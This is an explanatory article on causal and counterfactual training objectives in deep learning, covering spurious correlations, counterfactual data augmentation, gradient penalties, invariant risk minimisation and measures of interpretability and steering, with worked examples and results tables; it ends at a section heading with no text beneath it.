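# Causal and counterfactual training objectives in deep learning, and what they do for interpretability and control

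## What makes a training objective causal or counterfactual?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training sets them. Usually, a developer collects examples with known answers, chooses a loss (a measure of how wrong an output is), and runs an algorithm that adjusts the weights to minimise the average loss over the examples. Statisticians call this empirical risk minimisation. Causal and counterfactual training objectives add a requirement on how the network responds to a specified change in an input, an internal state, a reward or an explanation. Researchers hope these objectives will produce networks that keep working when conditions change and that people can understand and correct.

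A network trained in the ordinary way tends to use any feature that lowers its average error, regardless of why that feature predicts the answer. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures are in green pastures and most of the camels are in deserts, so the network can do well by labeling green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels. It then fails on an easy picture of a cow on a beach. The pasture is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the answer in the training data without causing it, so the correlation may not hold in new data.

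Much larger datasets and models have not removed the problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters on the public questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. Using only patterns in the questions, it beat every frontier model they tried on held-out questions, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models such as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro also kept 70–80% of their accuracy on six visual benchmarks when the images were missing. This doesn't quite show that these models ignore an image when they have one. Whether they do is a causal question, because testing it requires changing the image and seeing whether the model's answer changes.

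### A worked example

In a small example adapted from one by Arjovsky and colleagues, X1 is a random number from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Y = X1 + U and X2 = Y + V, where U and V are independent noise with the same distribution as X1. So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The task is to predict Y from X1 and X2, and the error is the average squared difference between the prediction and Y.

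The best predictor is 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2. Its error is 0.5·U − 0.5·V, which has variance 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The best predictor that uses only the cause is X1, whose error is U, with variance 1.0. Ordinary training will therefore use X2 to halve the error variance, even though X2 is a consequence of Y rather than a cause.

Suppose the effect of Y on X2 changes sign after training, so that X2 = −Y + V. The old predictor is then off by X1 + 1.5·U − 0.5·V, and its mean squared error is 1 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 3.5, which is worse than always predicting 0.

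| Predictor of Y | Error while X2 = Y + V | Error once X2 = −Y + V |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 0.5 | 3.5 |
| X1 (cause only) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ⅔·X2 (effect only) | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| always 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

*Causal Machine Learning*, a survey by Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), calls this sort of reliance on X2 "a feature, not a bug", because ignoring predictive information is wasteful unless there is a reason to forbid its use. That seems right, since if the link from Y to X2 will never change, giving up X2 doubles the error without making the model more robust. The case for a causal objective depends on expecting that the link may change, or on having another reason, such as fairness, to want the prediction to depend on X1 alone.

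### Seeing, doing and imagining

The equations for X1, Y and X2 make up a *structural causal model*, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from its direct causes and noise. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal definition, which also includes a probability distribution for the noise. Such a model can be used to answer three sorts of question, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl arranged as a ladder.

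Ordinary data are enough to learn which values tend to occur together. For example, if we observe only that X2 is 3, we should estimate Y at 2, because the best estimate from X2 alone is ⅔·X2.

To work out what happens if we act, we model the action as an *intervention*, which sets a variable to a chosen value regardless of what would normally determine it. In the model, we replace that variable's equation with a constant. Setting X2 to 3 doesn't affect Y, which still averages 0, but setting X1 to 3, usually written do(X1 = 3), moves the average of Y to 3.

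A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in one particular case if one variable had been different and the noise had stayed the same. Suppose X1 = 1, Y = 1.5 and X2 = 2, and we want to know what Y would have been if X1 had been 0. The standard method, which Kaddour and colleagues also describe, starts by working out the noise from the observed values, which gives U = 0.5 and V = 0.5. We then replace the equation for X1 with X1 = 0 and recompute everything downstream with the same noise, which gives Y = 0.5 and X2 = 1. Applying the intervention do(X1 = 0) to the whole population gives only a distribution for Y, with mean 0 and variance 1, because it doesn't use this case's noise.

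Observational, interventional and counterfactual questions can have very different answers. Bareinboim and colleagues construct a population in which 74% of patients who take a drug survive, compared with 32% of those who don't. But only 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if nobody did. Doctors in this population prescribe it mainly for a symptom that only patients with a natural resistance to the disease develop. The drug helps those patients but harms the others. Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

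More data of the same kind do not help. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost all structural causal models, data from one rung of the ladder cannot settle every question on the higher rungs. In the X1–Y–X2 example, we could instead draw X2 from a bell curve with variance 3, set Y to ⅔·X2 plus noise of variance ⅔, and set X1 to ½·Y plus noise of variance ½. The three variables would have the same joint distribution as before, so no amount of passive observation could distinguish the two models, even though X2 is now the cause of Y and X1 is the spurious feature. A causal objective therefore always needs an assumption, an experiment, or further data from changed conditions, none of which the ordinary training set provides.

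### The network as a causal model

So far the causal model has described the world that produces the data. Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) emphasise in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors* that a trained network is also a causal model. The two models can differ. X2 does not cause Y, but it causes the network's *prediction* of Y, since the network computes the prediction from it. If we raise X2 by 1 by hand, the predictor 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 rises by 0.5 while Y does not change. A causal objective can penalise that mismatch.

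Whether the predictor looks correct depends on the intervention. If we instead raise X1 by 1 and let the change pass through Y to X2, Y rises by 1 and the prediction rises by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which is correct. A developer who tested the predictor only in this way would find no fault in it. Kancheti and colleagues distinguish a feature's total effect, which includes its effect through other features, from its direct effect with the other features held fixed, and they derive a different training penalty for each.

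The short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* points out that no one can rerun an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have fared without it. But we can run a network twice on the same input with a single number changed, so we can answer counterfactual questions about its own computation exactly and with little compute. We can't do the same for counterfactuals about the world behind the input, such as what review the same customer would have written in a better mood.

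### The form of the loss

Most causal objectives fit one template:

total loss = task loss + λ · causal loss

The task loss is the ordinary training loss. The causal loss measures how far the network's response to some change differs from the response the designer requires, and the penalty weight λ sets how much that difference counts. For a predictor a·X1 + b·X2, the causal loss could be the squared change in the prediction from raising X2 by 1, which is b². When λ is 0, training gives b = 0.5 as before. As λ grows, b shrinks towards 0 and the error rises towards 1.0.

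Recent systems follow the same pattern. *CIGPose* (2026), a method for locating points on the human body in images, adds to its task loss a penalty, weighted by λ, that applies when an intervention on some body points disturbs predictions for points that should not have changed. *Faithful Action-unit Causal Reasoning for Counterfactually Faithful Emotion Explanations* (2026) recognises emotions from small facial movements, using a graph of which movements count as causes of which emotions. Its causal loss has two parts. The first requires that removing a movement marked as a cause shift the emotion's score in the expected direction by at least a set margin. The second requires that removing an irrelevant movement leave the score unchanged, with a penalty that grows with the square of any change. A network that ignored its input would satisfy the second requirement perfectly, which is one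 reason to include the first.

A developer can add a separate causal term to the loss, or put the causal assumption in the data by editing training examples, giving the edited versions the right answers and training as usual.

"Counterfactual" is, strictly, a stronger word than "causal". In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) call a predictor counterfactually invariant to a factor if its output for each input is the same as for the version of that input that would have existed had the factor been different. They contrast this with a weaker condition, which requires only that the overall distribution of outputs stay the same. Suppose changing every applicant's recorded sex would make a loan model reject a thousand people it had accepted and accept a thousand it had rejected. The model would meet the weaker condition because the totals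 stay the same, but it would fail the stronger one because two thousand applicants would get a different decision.

What the designer changes, and what the designer has to know beforehand, depends on where the causal assumption enters:

| Where it enters | The change or comparison | Required response | Prior knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited inputs | Alter one feature of an example, such as a name in a review | The answer changes only if the true answer does | Which features should matter |
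| Environments (data sources with the same task under different conditions) | Compare the sources | The features in use relate to the answer in the same way everywhere | That spurious links vary between the sources and causal ones hold |
| Activations (the numbers a network computes inside itself while processing an input) | Replace some of them with those from another input | The output that a chosen causal model predicts | A causal model of the task |
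| Named concepts | Correct an intermediate value that has a human label | The answer follows the correction | A list of concepts, usually with labelled examples |
| Rewards | Alter a property of an answer that deserves no credit, such as padding | The score stays the same | Which properties make an answer good |
| Explanations | Alter the input in a way that the explanation bears on | The answer changes as the explanation implies | Which alterations make a fair test |

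Errors in the last column are the hardest to notice. Veitch and colleagues show, for instance, that the correct penalty for a text classifier depends on whether the text causes the label (a review's wording affects how many readers vote it helpful) or the label causes the text (a reviewer's star rating shapes what the reviewer writes). With the wrong penalty, training may fail to produce the intended invariance or discard useful information.

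### Measuring interpretability and controllability

Settling whether a neural network is fair or safe to deploy takes an account of it in human terms. Anyone can walk through a network's operations one by one, as a post from the Stanford AI Lab notes, but that doesn't provide such an account. *Interpretability*, as a measurable quantity, is how well the account predicts what the network does when something changes. One measure is interchange intervention accuracy. Researchers replace part of the network's activations with those from another input, and count how often the output matches the prediction of a stated causal model. The same post reports that a network can have perfect accuracy on its task and still fall short on this measure. Another measure is counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who reads a model's explanation can predict the model's answer to a changed input.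 A weaker and very common measure is how well a probe, a small classifier, can read a variable off the activations.

*Controllability* is how reliably a deliberate change to a model's inputs, concepts or activations produces the intended change in behaviour and no other. Avoiding unintended changes is often the harder part. Much of the evidence comes from steering, in which someone adds a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measures how strongly steering each behaviour changes the others in three open models. With perfect control, steering a behaviour would change only that behaviour. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also scores the damage to language quality, general capabilities and safety.

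A high probe score shows that a variable can be read from a model, but it is not by itself evidence that the variable can be controlled. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested both on Pythia, a family of research language models with saved copies from many stages of training. Probes read the target variables almost perfectly from the earliest copy onwards, scoring at least 0.990, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Yet in 43 of 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering along the direction the probe had found was no more effective than a random push of the same size. Xun used only the simplest kind of steering, a single push at a single place, so more elaborate interventions might have worked.

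The inference also fails in the other direction. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that if an edit to the activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, this shows that the edit has that effect under the tested conditions, not that anyone has found the mechanism of refusal. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested an internal feature of a small Gemma model that earlier researchers had found tends to be active for people, films and places the model knows nothing about. Steering it hard raised the share of questions the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But setting it to values that it takes on ordinary inputs had almost no effect, and values copied from matched questions reproduced only about 0.12 of the natural difference in declining, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The strong steering had presumably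 worked through routes that the feature does not normally engage. In a much smaller model, by contrast, a set of 147 features for subject–verb agreement reproduced about 0.95 of the natural difference on the same test.

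## Can edited examples teach a model to ignore what should not matter?

In *counterfactual data augmentation*, a developer changes one feature of a labelled example, corrects the label if necessary, and trains the model on both versions. Some edits change a feature that determines the label, as when "the food was amazing" becomes "the food was awful" and the label goes from positive to negative. Others change a feature that should make no difference, such as the pronoun in "the doctor ran because he is late", and keep the label.

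Label-flipping edits can also break spurious correlations that the editor never noticed. Suppose the word "romantic" occurs in 100 film reviews, 80 of them positive, so a network can improve its predictions by treating the word as praise. An editor rewrites all 100 to give the opposite verdict but keeps "romantic", since the verdict doesn't depend on it. The rewritten reviews are 20 positive and 80 negative. In the combined data, the word occurs in 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, so it no longer predicts the label. The editor has to know what makes a review positive, but not which irrelevant words correlate with positive reviews in this dataset.

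### Reviews and sentence pairs edited by people

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, tried this on 2,500 film reviews from IMDb. They paid crowd workers $0.65 per revision to edit reviews so that the opposite verdict fit, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. One worker changed the description of a scene from "worst" to "wildest" and the rating from 3 stars to 8. The table gives the accuracy (in %) of two networks trained on different mixtures. The recurrent network learned only from these reviews, whereas BERT had already learned from a large body of general text.

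| Training reviews | Recurrent network, original / edited test reviews | BERT, original / edited test reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 edited | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 1,700 original + 1,700 edited | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |
| 19,000 original + 1,700 edited | 88.7 / 79.5 | 93.2 / 93.9 |

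The recurrent network trained on original reviews did little better than chance on edited ones. The fairest comparison uses equal amounts of training data. With 3,400 training reviews, using edits for half of them lowered BERT's accuracy by 1.7 points on original reviews and raised it by 9 points on edited ones. Adding the edits to 19,000 originals did not lower its accuracy on original reviews.

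The same workers wrote the training and test edits under the same instructions, so some of this gain could come from the model learning how those workers edit. BERT could learn to tell edited reviews from originals with 77% accuracy. Text from other sources is a better test, and BERT also scored higher there when trained on the mixed data than on an equal number of originals. It scored 85.1% against 80.0% on Amazon reviews, 82.9% against 79.3% on Twitter posts, and 89.4% against 85.3% on Yelp reviews.

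Kaushik and colleagues also had workers edit sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one sentence, the premise, implies a second, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A network given only the hypotheses still got 69% of the original pairs right, about twice the 35% it would get by always choosing the most common label. The workers rewrote premises so that the same hypothesis appeared with each of the three labels, and they rewrote hypotheses in a similar way. When the hypothesis-only network was trained on edited pairs alone, its accuracy on the originals fell to 32%. BERT, which was given both sentences, scored 64.6% on pairs with edited premises after training on a mix of 8,300 original and edited pairs. It scored 44.6% after training on 8,300 original pairs and only 54.3% after training on 500,000. The mixed training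 lowered its accuracy on original pairs by about 4 points.

### When the edits cover too little

These inference results all come from SNLI and edits of it. *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) tested models on other data and found that the edited pairs helped no more than a similar number of ordinary ones. The edited pairs sometimes made models less robust on test sets built to expose shortcuts. If editing an example takes a worker about as long as writing a new one, the money is better spent on new examples.

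Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose the premise is that a lady's two children are eating a pizza. A worker can turn the hypothesis "the two children are eating" into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking". A model learns from that pair that verbs matter. But because "two" appears with both labels, as a spurious word would, the model also learns to disregard numbers. It may then miss the contradiction in "the three children are eating".

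A small linear example shows how much harm this can do. The label Y is +1 or −1, and A, B and S each equal Y plus independent noise of variance 1. A and B stand for parts of the meaning that always go with the label, such as the verb and the number, and S is a spurious feature. We fit a linear predictor by least squares and use the sign of its output as the predicted label.

| Training data | Weights on A, B, S | Accuracy while S follows Y | Once S is pure noise | Once S follows −Y |
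|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | ¼, ¼, ¼ | 95.8% | 87.6% | 71.8% |
| Plus edits that reverse A and B | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | 92.1% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Plus edits that reverse A only | ½, 0, 0 | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |

If the editor reverses A and the label but leaves B alone, B disagrees with the label in every edited example, just as S does, and the predictor stops using both. Partial editing is still better than no editing if the spurious link reverses, but worse if the link disappears. For a link that disappears, Joshi and He prove in a similar linear model that edits covering too little of the reliable signal give a larger error than no edits.

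They found the same pattern in Kaushik and colleagues' sentence pairs. They sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa, a relative of BERT pretrained on more text, on 700 original pairs plus 700 edits of one type. After training on edits that only insert words, RoBERTa scored 79.3% on other insertions, compared with 74.9% after training on the same amount of ordinary data. But it did worse than with ordinary data on word replacements (67.8% against 75.2%) and changes of negation (55.0% against 69.3%). Including more types of edit, with the total held fixed, raised accuracy on MNLI, a different collection of sentence pairs. Yet when the edited dataset included all its types, RoBERTa still scored lower on MNLI than it did with ordinary pairs (70.0% against 73.8%).

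The edits also strengthened a spurious link between "not" and contradiction. Sentence pairs with "not" were already mostly contradictions in the original data, and even more so in the edited data, presumably because adding "not" is an easy way to write a contradiction. On test pairs that exploit this link, accuracy was 49.6% with the edited data and 57.5% without it. Editing may have worked better for film reviews because a long review gives its verdict in many places and the editor has to change several of them, whereas changing one word is often enough to flip the label of a sentence pair.

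### Edits written by language models

Researchers have since moved from human editors to trained editing models and then to prompted language models, as *COFFEQA* (2026) describes. *Few-Shot Knowledge Distillation of LLMs With Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) includes a typical prompt, which requests the smallest change that flips a review's sentiment. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to preference data for reward models, which learn from human preferences to score another model's answers.

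Language models make it easy to aim edits at a known weakness. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) finds the two-word phrases most closely tied to one label, then has a language model write examples with the same phrase and a different label. But the models don't always edit well. In an example from *iFlip* (2026), a hypothesis about a man making designs in the dirt outside has to be edited so that it contradicts its premise. The first attempt only replaces "outside" with "outdoors", and the label stays the same. The second has the man cleaning a carpet indoors, which flips the label but changes nearly everything else too. A network trained on such an edit learns little about which part of the sentence mattered.

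Results from training on these edits are mixed. *Macro* (2026) compared several ways of generating them on two multilingual classification datasets. Only edits from its own specially trained editor improved accuracy on both, and edits from a directly prompted model lowered it by 0.8% and 2.2%. But spurious features still help on these ordinary test sets, so augmentation should help more on test sets where they don't. In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), translated edits in several languages helped noticeably more than English edits alone, especially in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. *CoBA* (2025) notes that data made to correct one model's biases may not work for another model.

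Language models do much better when the edit is narrow and the label stays fixed. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six open models to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. In the training data, gender went with occupation 95% of the time, and in the test data the link was reversed. The models scored 0.271 on a ranking measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without retraining them, Matton and colleagues had Claude Opus write a male and a female version of each test biography and took a weighted average of a model's predictions for the two. The score rose to 0.930, close to the 0.938 of models trained on gender-balanced data.

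The averaging works because, under their causal assumptions, gender shifts the log-odds of every prediction by a fixed amount, here about 2.9 up or down. A biography whose correct probability of "attorney" is 73% gets 13% in one version and 98% in the other. The plain average, 55%, is wrong, but the averages still rank biographies correctly because the shift is the same for all of them. With the right weights, the average also recovers the 73%. The method requires knowing the shortcut beforehand and being able to edit it cleanly.

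### Invariance without edited pairs

Edited examples are often impossible to produce. For instance, there is no general way to reverse the sentiment of a review without changing anything else. For these cases, Veitch and colleagues derive signs that a model is counterfactually invariant to an attribute Z. A developer can check for these signs in ordinary data, as long as the data record Z for each example. Which sign to check for, like which penalty to use, depends on whether the label Y causes the text or the text causes Y.

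In film reviews, the reviewer's rating Y shapes the text X. Let Z be the film's genre, and suppose 80% of comedy reviews and 40% of horror reviews are favourable. A predictor that infers the rating perfectly and ignores genre will predict "favourable" at those same rates, so its output should be associated with genre. But among favourable reviews, it predicts "favourable" every time, whatever the genre. Training should therefore require the output f(X) to be independent of Z among examples with the same label, written f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

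Now suppose the text causes the label. Y is whether readers vote a product review helpful, and Z is the review's sentiment. All the positive reviews are of books, whose readers vote every review helpful, and all the negative ones are of clothes, whose buyers vote only detailed reviews helpful. Half the reviews in each group are detailed. A predictor that uses only detail ignores sentiment and predicts "helpful" for half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones, so its output is independent of Z overall, f(X) ⊥ Z. Among the reviews that readers voted helpful, however, it predicts "helpful" for half of the positive ones and all of the negative ones. Imposing the film-review condition would therefore penalise this predictor even though it ignores sentiment.

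(In this second example a common cause, the type of product, links sentiment to votes. If the link comes only from how someone selected the data, and is purely spurious, the within-label condition applies again.)

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty. The marginal penalty is a distance between the distribution of outputs when Z = 0 and when Z = 1. The conditional penalty computes the same distance separately for each label and adds the results. They fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews with each penalty, then swapped positive and negative adjectives in the test reviews and measured how far the predictions moved. When the task was to predict whether the product was clothing, a label that affects the text, the conditional penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swaps, while the marginal penalty made them more sensitive than using no penalty. When the task was to predict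 helpfulness, only the marginal penalty kept accuracy up as the link between sentiment and helpfulness changed. Without a penalty, accuracy fell below chance once the link strongly reversed.

Even the right condition is necessary but not sufficient, for the same reason as in the loan example. A developer also may not want full invariance. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer review, and readers may find it more helpful because it is longer. A predictor that is invariant to sentiment then cannot use length either, although length would be useful under any conditions.

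With open-ended answers from a language model, there is no label to compare, and the edited attribute is sometimes relevant. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender, and separated the pairs that should get the same answer from those where the difference matters. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning against a reward model. Ordinary training improved the answers overall but widened the differences between answers to the two versions of a prompt. This was partly because the reward model tended to score the same answer higher when the prompt described a white or male person.

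Demir and colleagues tried several objectives to counter this. Matching the model's next-word probabilities across the two prompts worked well on yes/no benchmarks, but longer answers began alike and then diverged. The best objective for open-ended answers swaps the demographic words in one set of answers, scores both sets under the same prompt, and penalises any gap between their average scores. All the objectives slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it.

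### Penalising the effect of an input

Another way to do without edited examples is to penalise the network's sensitivity directly. The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes as that input changes. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, have an expert mark, for each training example, the inputs that should not matter, and use

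total loss = task loss + λ · (sum of squared gradients for the marked inputs)

together with a standard penalty on large weights. (They take the gradient of the log-probabilities, summed over the possible answers.) For the linear predictor a·X1 + b·X2 with X2 marked, the gradient is b, so this is the penalty b² from the earlier example.

Ross and colleagues tested the gradient penalty on images of handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An ordinary network got 55% of the test images right. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, the same network got about 96% right, matching its accuracy on digits without squares. The validation data contain the same misleading squares and can't be used to choose λ, so Ross and colleagues recommend raising it until the two main terms of the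 loss are about equal in size. When nobody can mark the inputs, they suggest training a network, marking whatever it was most sensitive to, and training another. One round was enough to stop the network relying on the squares, but someone still has to judge which of the resulting networks relies on the right features. A small gradient also guarantees only that small changes have little effect, so a network could still respond if the square were removed altogether.

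Kancheti and colleagues extend the penalty from "no effect" to any shape of effect an expert can specify, such as a house price that rises with the number of rooms. They penalise the network when its gradient differs from the slope of the expert's curve by more than a set tolerance. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, they required race to have no direct effect. The error in the network's learned effect for African American defendants fell from 0.055 to 0.016, and accuracy fell from 67.9% to 67.1%. Race could still influence the prediction through other features. To control this indirect influence, the developer needs to know how the features affect one another.

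The method assumes that the expert's shape is correct. On house prices in Boston, imposing three such shapes lowered accuracy from 88.2% to 85.3%. Accuracy could have dropped because the network stopped using a spurious feature or because the expert was wrong, and we can't tell which from test data drawn from the same source as the training data.

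## Can differences between datasets take the place of edited examples?

Someone who edits training examples has to know which features should matter. A developer who doesn't know may still have data from several environments, such as pictures taken in different countries, and Arjovsky and colleagues propose learning from the differences between them. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between grass and cows varies between the countries, but a cow's shape indicates a cow in both. Developers usually shuffle all their data together before training, which destroys the information about how the environments differ.

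### Invariant prediction

In a structural causal model, the equation for the outcome Y stays the same when someone intervenes on the other variables. If environments differ only by such interventions, Y has the same relation to its direct causes in all of them, but its relation to its effects will often change. Invariant prediction reverses this reasoning by searching for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment and treating them as the causes.

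An earlier method, which Peters and colleagues published in 2016, tests sets of measured variables for this property. The number of sets doubles with each extra variable, and a single pixel isn't a sensible candidate for a cause anyway. Arjovsky and colleagues instead have a network learn the features. Their method, *invariant risk minimisation* (IRM), splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. A single w has to be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training environment. Writing R^e for the risk, or average loss, in environment e, the problem is:

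minimise Σ_e R^e(w∘Φ), provided that w minimises R^e(w∘Φ) in every environment e

For the usual losses, the condition means that examples with the same features have the same average outcome in every environment.

Two simpler methods do not achieve this. The first is to minimise the loss in the worst training environment. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this amounts to ordinary training with some environments weighted more heavily, so the model will still use a spurious feature that helps in all of them. The second is to require the features to have the same distribution in every environment, which would rule out a genuine cause that is more common in one environment than another.

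### From the condition to a usable loss

The condition is hard to train with, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty for how far w is from the best classifier in each environment. The gradient of the risk with respect to w is a better measure of this than the distance between the two classifiers. If Φ passes on a spurious feature multiplied by a small number c, the best classifier can undo this by multiplying the feature by 1/c. The distance then grows without limit as c approaches 0, the value they want, and suddenly drops when c is exactly 0. For a convex loss and a linear classifier, the gradient is zero exactly when w is the best classifier, and it changes smoothly with c.

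This leaves a loophole. If training halves all the features and doubles w, the predictions stay the same but the penalty shrinks. Arjovsky and colleagues close the loophole by fixing w. They show that, for linear predictors, w can simply be the number 1, in which case Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a dummy that multiplies it. The resulting loss, IRMv1, is:

total loss = Σ_e [ R^e(Φ) + λ · (dR^e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)² ]

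The derivative measures how much the loss in an environment would change if we scaled the predictions up or down slightly. The training objective adds a penalty if scaling them would reduce the loss in any environment.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example of how this works. The outcome Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the inputs X1 and X2 are also +1 or −1. X1 matches Y 75% of the time in both training environments, while X2 matches Y 90% of the time in the first and 80% in the second. If the loss is half the squared error, the derivative for a prediction φ is the average of φ² minus the average of φ·Y.

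For the predictor c·X2, the derivative is c(c − 0.8) in the first environment and c(c − 0.6) in the second. Both are zero only when c = 0. For c·X1, the derivative is c(c − 0.5) in both environments, so 0.5·X1 has no penalty.

| Predictor | Loss, summed over both environments | Sum of squared derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7·X2 | 0.51 | 0.0098 |
| 0.5·X1 | 0.75 | 0 |

The penalty on 0.7·X2 is much smaller than its advantage in ordinary loss, so 0.5·X1 has the lower total loss only when λ exceeds about 24.

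### The Colored MNIST test

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an image version of this problem. They labelled handwritten digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random, so predictions from the digit's shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. They coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of the images in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test images.

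| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible using shape only | 75% | 75% |

The ordinary network mostly learned the colours, so it did much worse than chance when the link reversed. IRMv1 learned to rely mainly on shape without a developer having to identify colour as the problem. A developer who knew that colour was the problem could have removed it and gained another 6 points.

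The comparison was somewhat unfair to ordinary training. As Kamath and colleagues point out, Arjovsky and colleagues chose the settings for IRMv1, such as λ, partly by accuracy in the test environment, but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily. Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment many times with random settings and a squared-error loss, and IRMv1 still did much better than ordinary training on the test images. But a developer facing an unknown environment has no test images to use in choosing a network. When Kamath and colleagues instead chose the network that scored best on IRMv1's own training objective, it had a higher test loss than a model that always outputs 0.

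### Why invariance in training may not carry over

With few environments, a combination of spurious features can look invariant. For example, a classifier that tells cows from camels might use a score for grass and a score for fences, each with independent noise of variance 1. In one country the scores average 1 and 0.5 for cows, and in another they average 0.5 and 1. The averages for camels have the opposite signs. Neither score has a stable relation to the label, but their sum averages 1.5 for cows in both countries, so IRM will accept it. A third country where both scores average −1 for cows would show that the sum is spurious too.

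In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) prove the general result for a linear model of this kind. The best solution to the IRM problem is the truly invariant predictor only if environments outnumber the features whose link to the label varies. Otherwise, the best solution uses some of those varying features. A predictor that uses only the varying features can even satisfy IRM's condition and have lower training error than the invariant predictor. The proof assumes unlimited data from each environment, so collecting more examples from the same environments doesn't help. Colored MNIST is an easy case because it has two environments and one spurious feature. Photographs may have thousands of such features, and developers rarely have thousands of environments.

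If the features can be any function of the input, even a large number of environments may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that ignores the varying features on inputs resembling the training data and uses them on all other inputs, as an ordinarily trained model would. Its IRM penalty is almost zero because it ignores those features on nearly all the training data. In a sufficiently different environment, it uses them on nearly all inputs, and if the spurious links reverse there, it is wrong almost every time. This shows that such a solution exists and scores well on the objective, but not that training will find it. Still, a low penalty is weak evidence about how a model will perform in a very different environment.

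Kamath and colleagues found a separate problem, that IRMv1 imposes a weaker condition than IRM does. In a second version of their example, X1 matches Y 90% of the time in every environment, and X2 matches it 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. When X1 and X2 are both +1, the correct average for Y is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second. When X1 is +1 and X2 is −1, it is 0.385 and 0.5. One predictor that satisfies IRMv1 outputs 0.956 in the first case and 0.294 in the second. Its outputs are too far from zero when the inputs agree and too close to zero when they disagree. In both environments these errors cancel, so scaling all the predictions up or down wouldn't help, and the penalty is zero. The predictor fails the full IRM condition because a classifier that adjusted the two cases separately would do better.

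| Trained by | Loss in training environments | Loss when X2 matches Y only 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 and 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 and 0.18 | 0.18 |
| IRMv1 with very large λ | 0.15 and 0.17 | 0.38 |

So a stronger penalty makes the model depend *more* on the spurious input here. Adding training environments in which X2 matches Y more than 72% of the time doesn't change the solution. All three predictors give the same yes-or-no answers because their sign always follows X1, so the damage is to their confidence. But when Kamath and colleagues trained networks on a matching version of Colored MNIST, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training.

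Finite samples also make exact invariance almost impossible to satisfy, because even a truly invariant feature will have a slightly different relation to the label in each sample. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which IRM works and changed the matching rates by half a percentage point or less. The only predictor that still satisfied the constraint exactly was the one that always outputs 0. So λ has to be large enough to outweigh the benefit of the spurious feature but not so large that it penalizes sampling noise, and nobody has a principled way to set it.

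### Comparison with ordinary training

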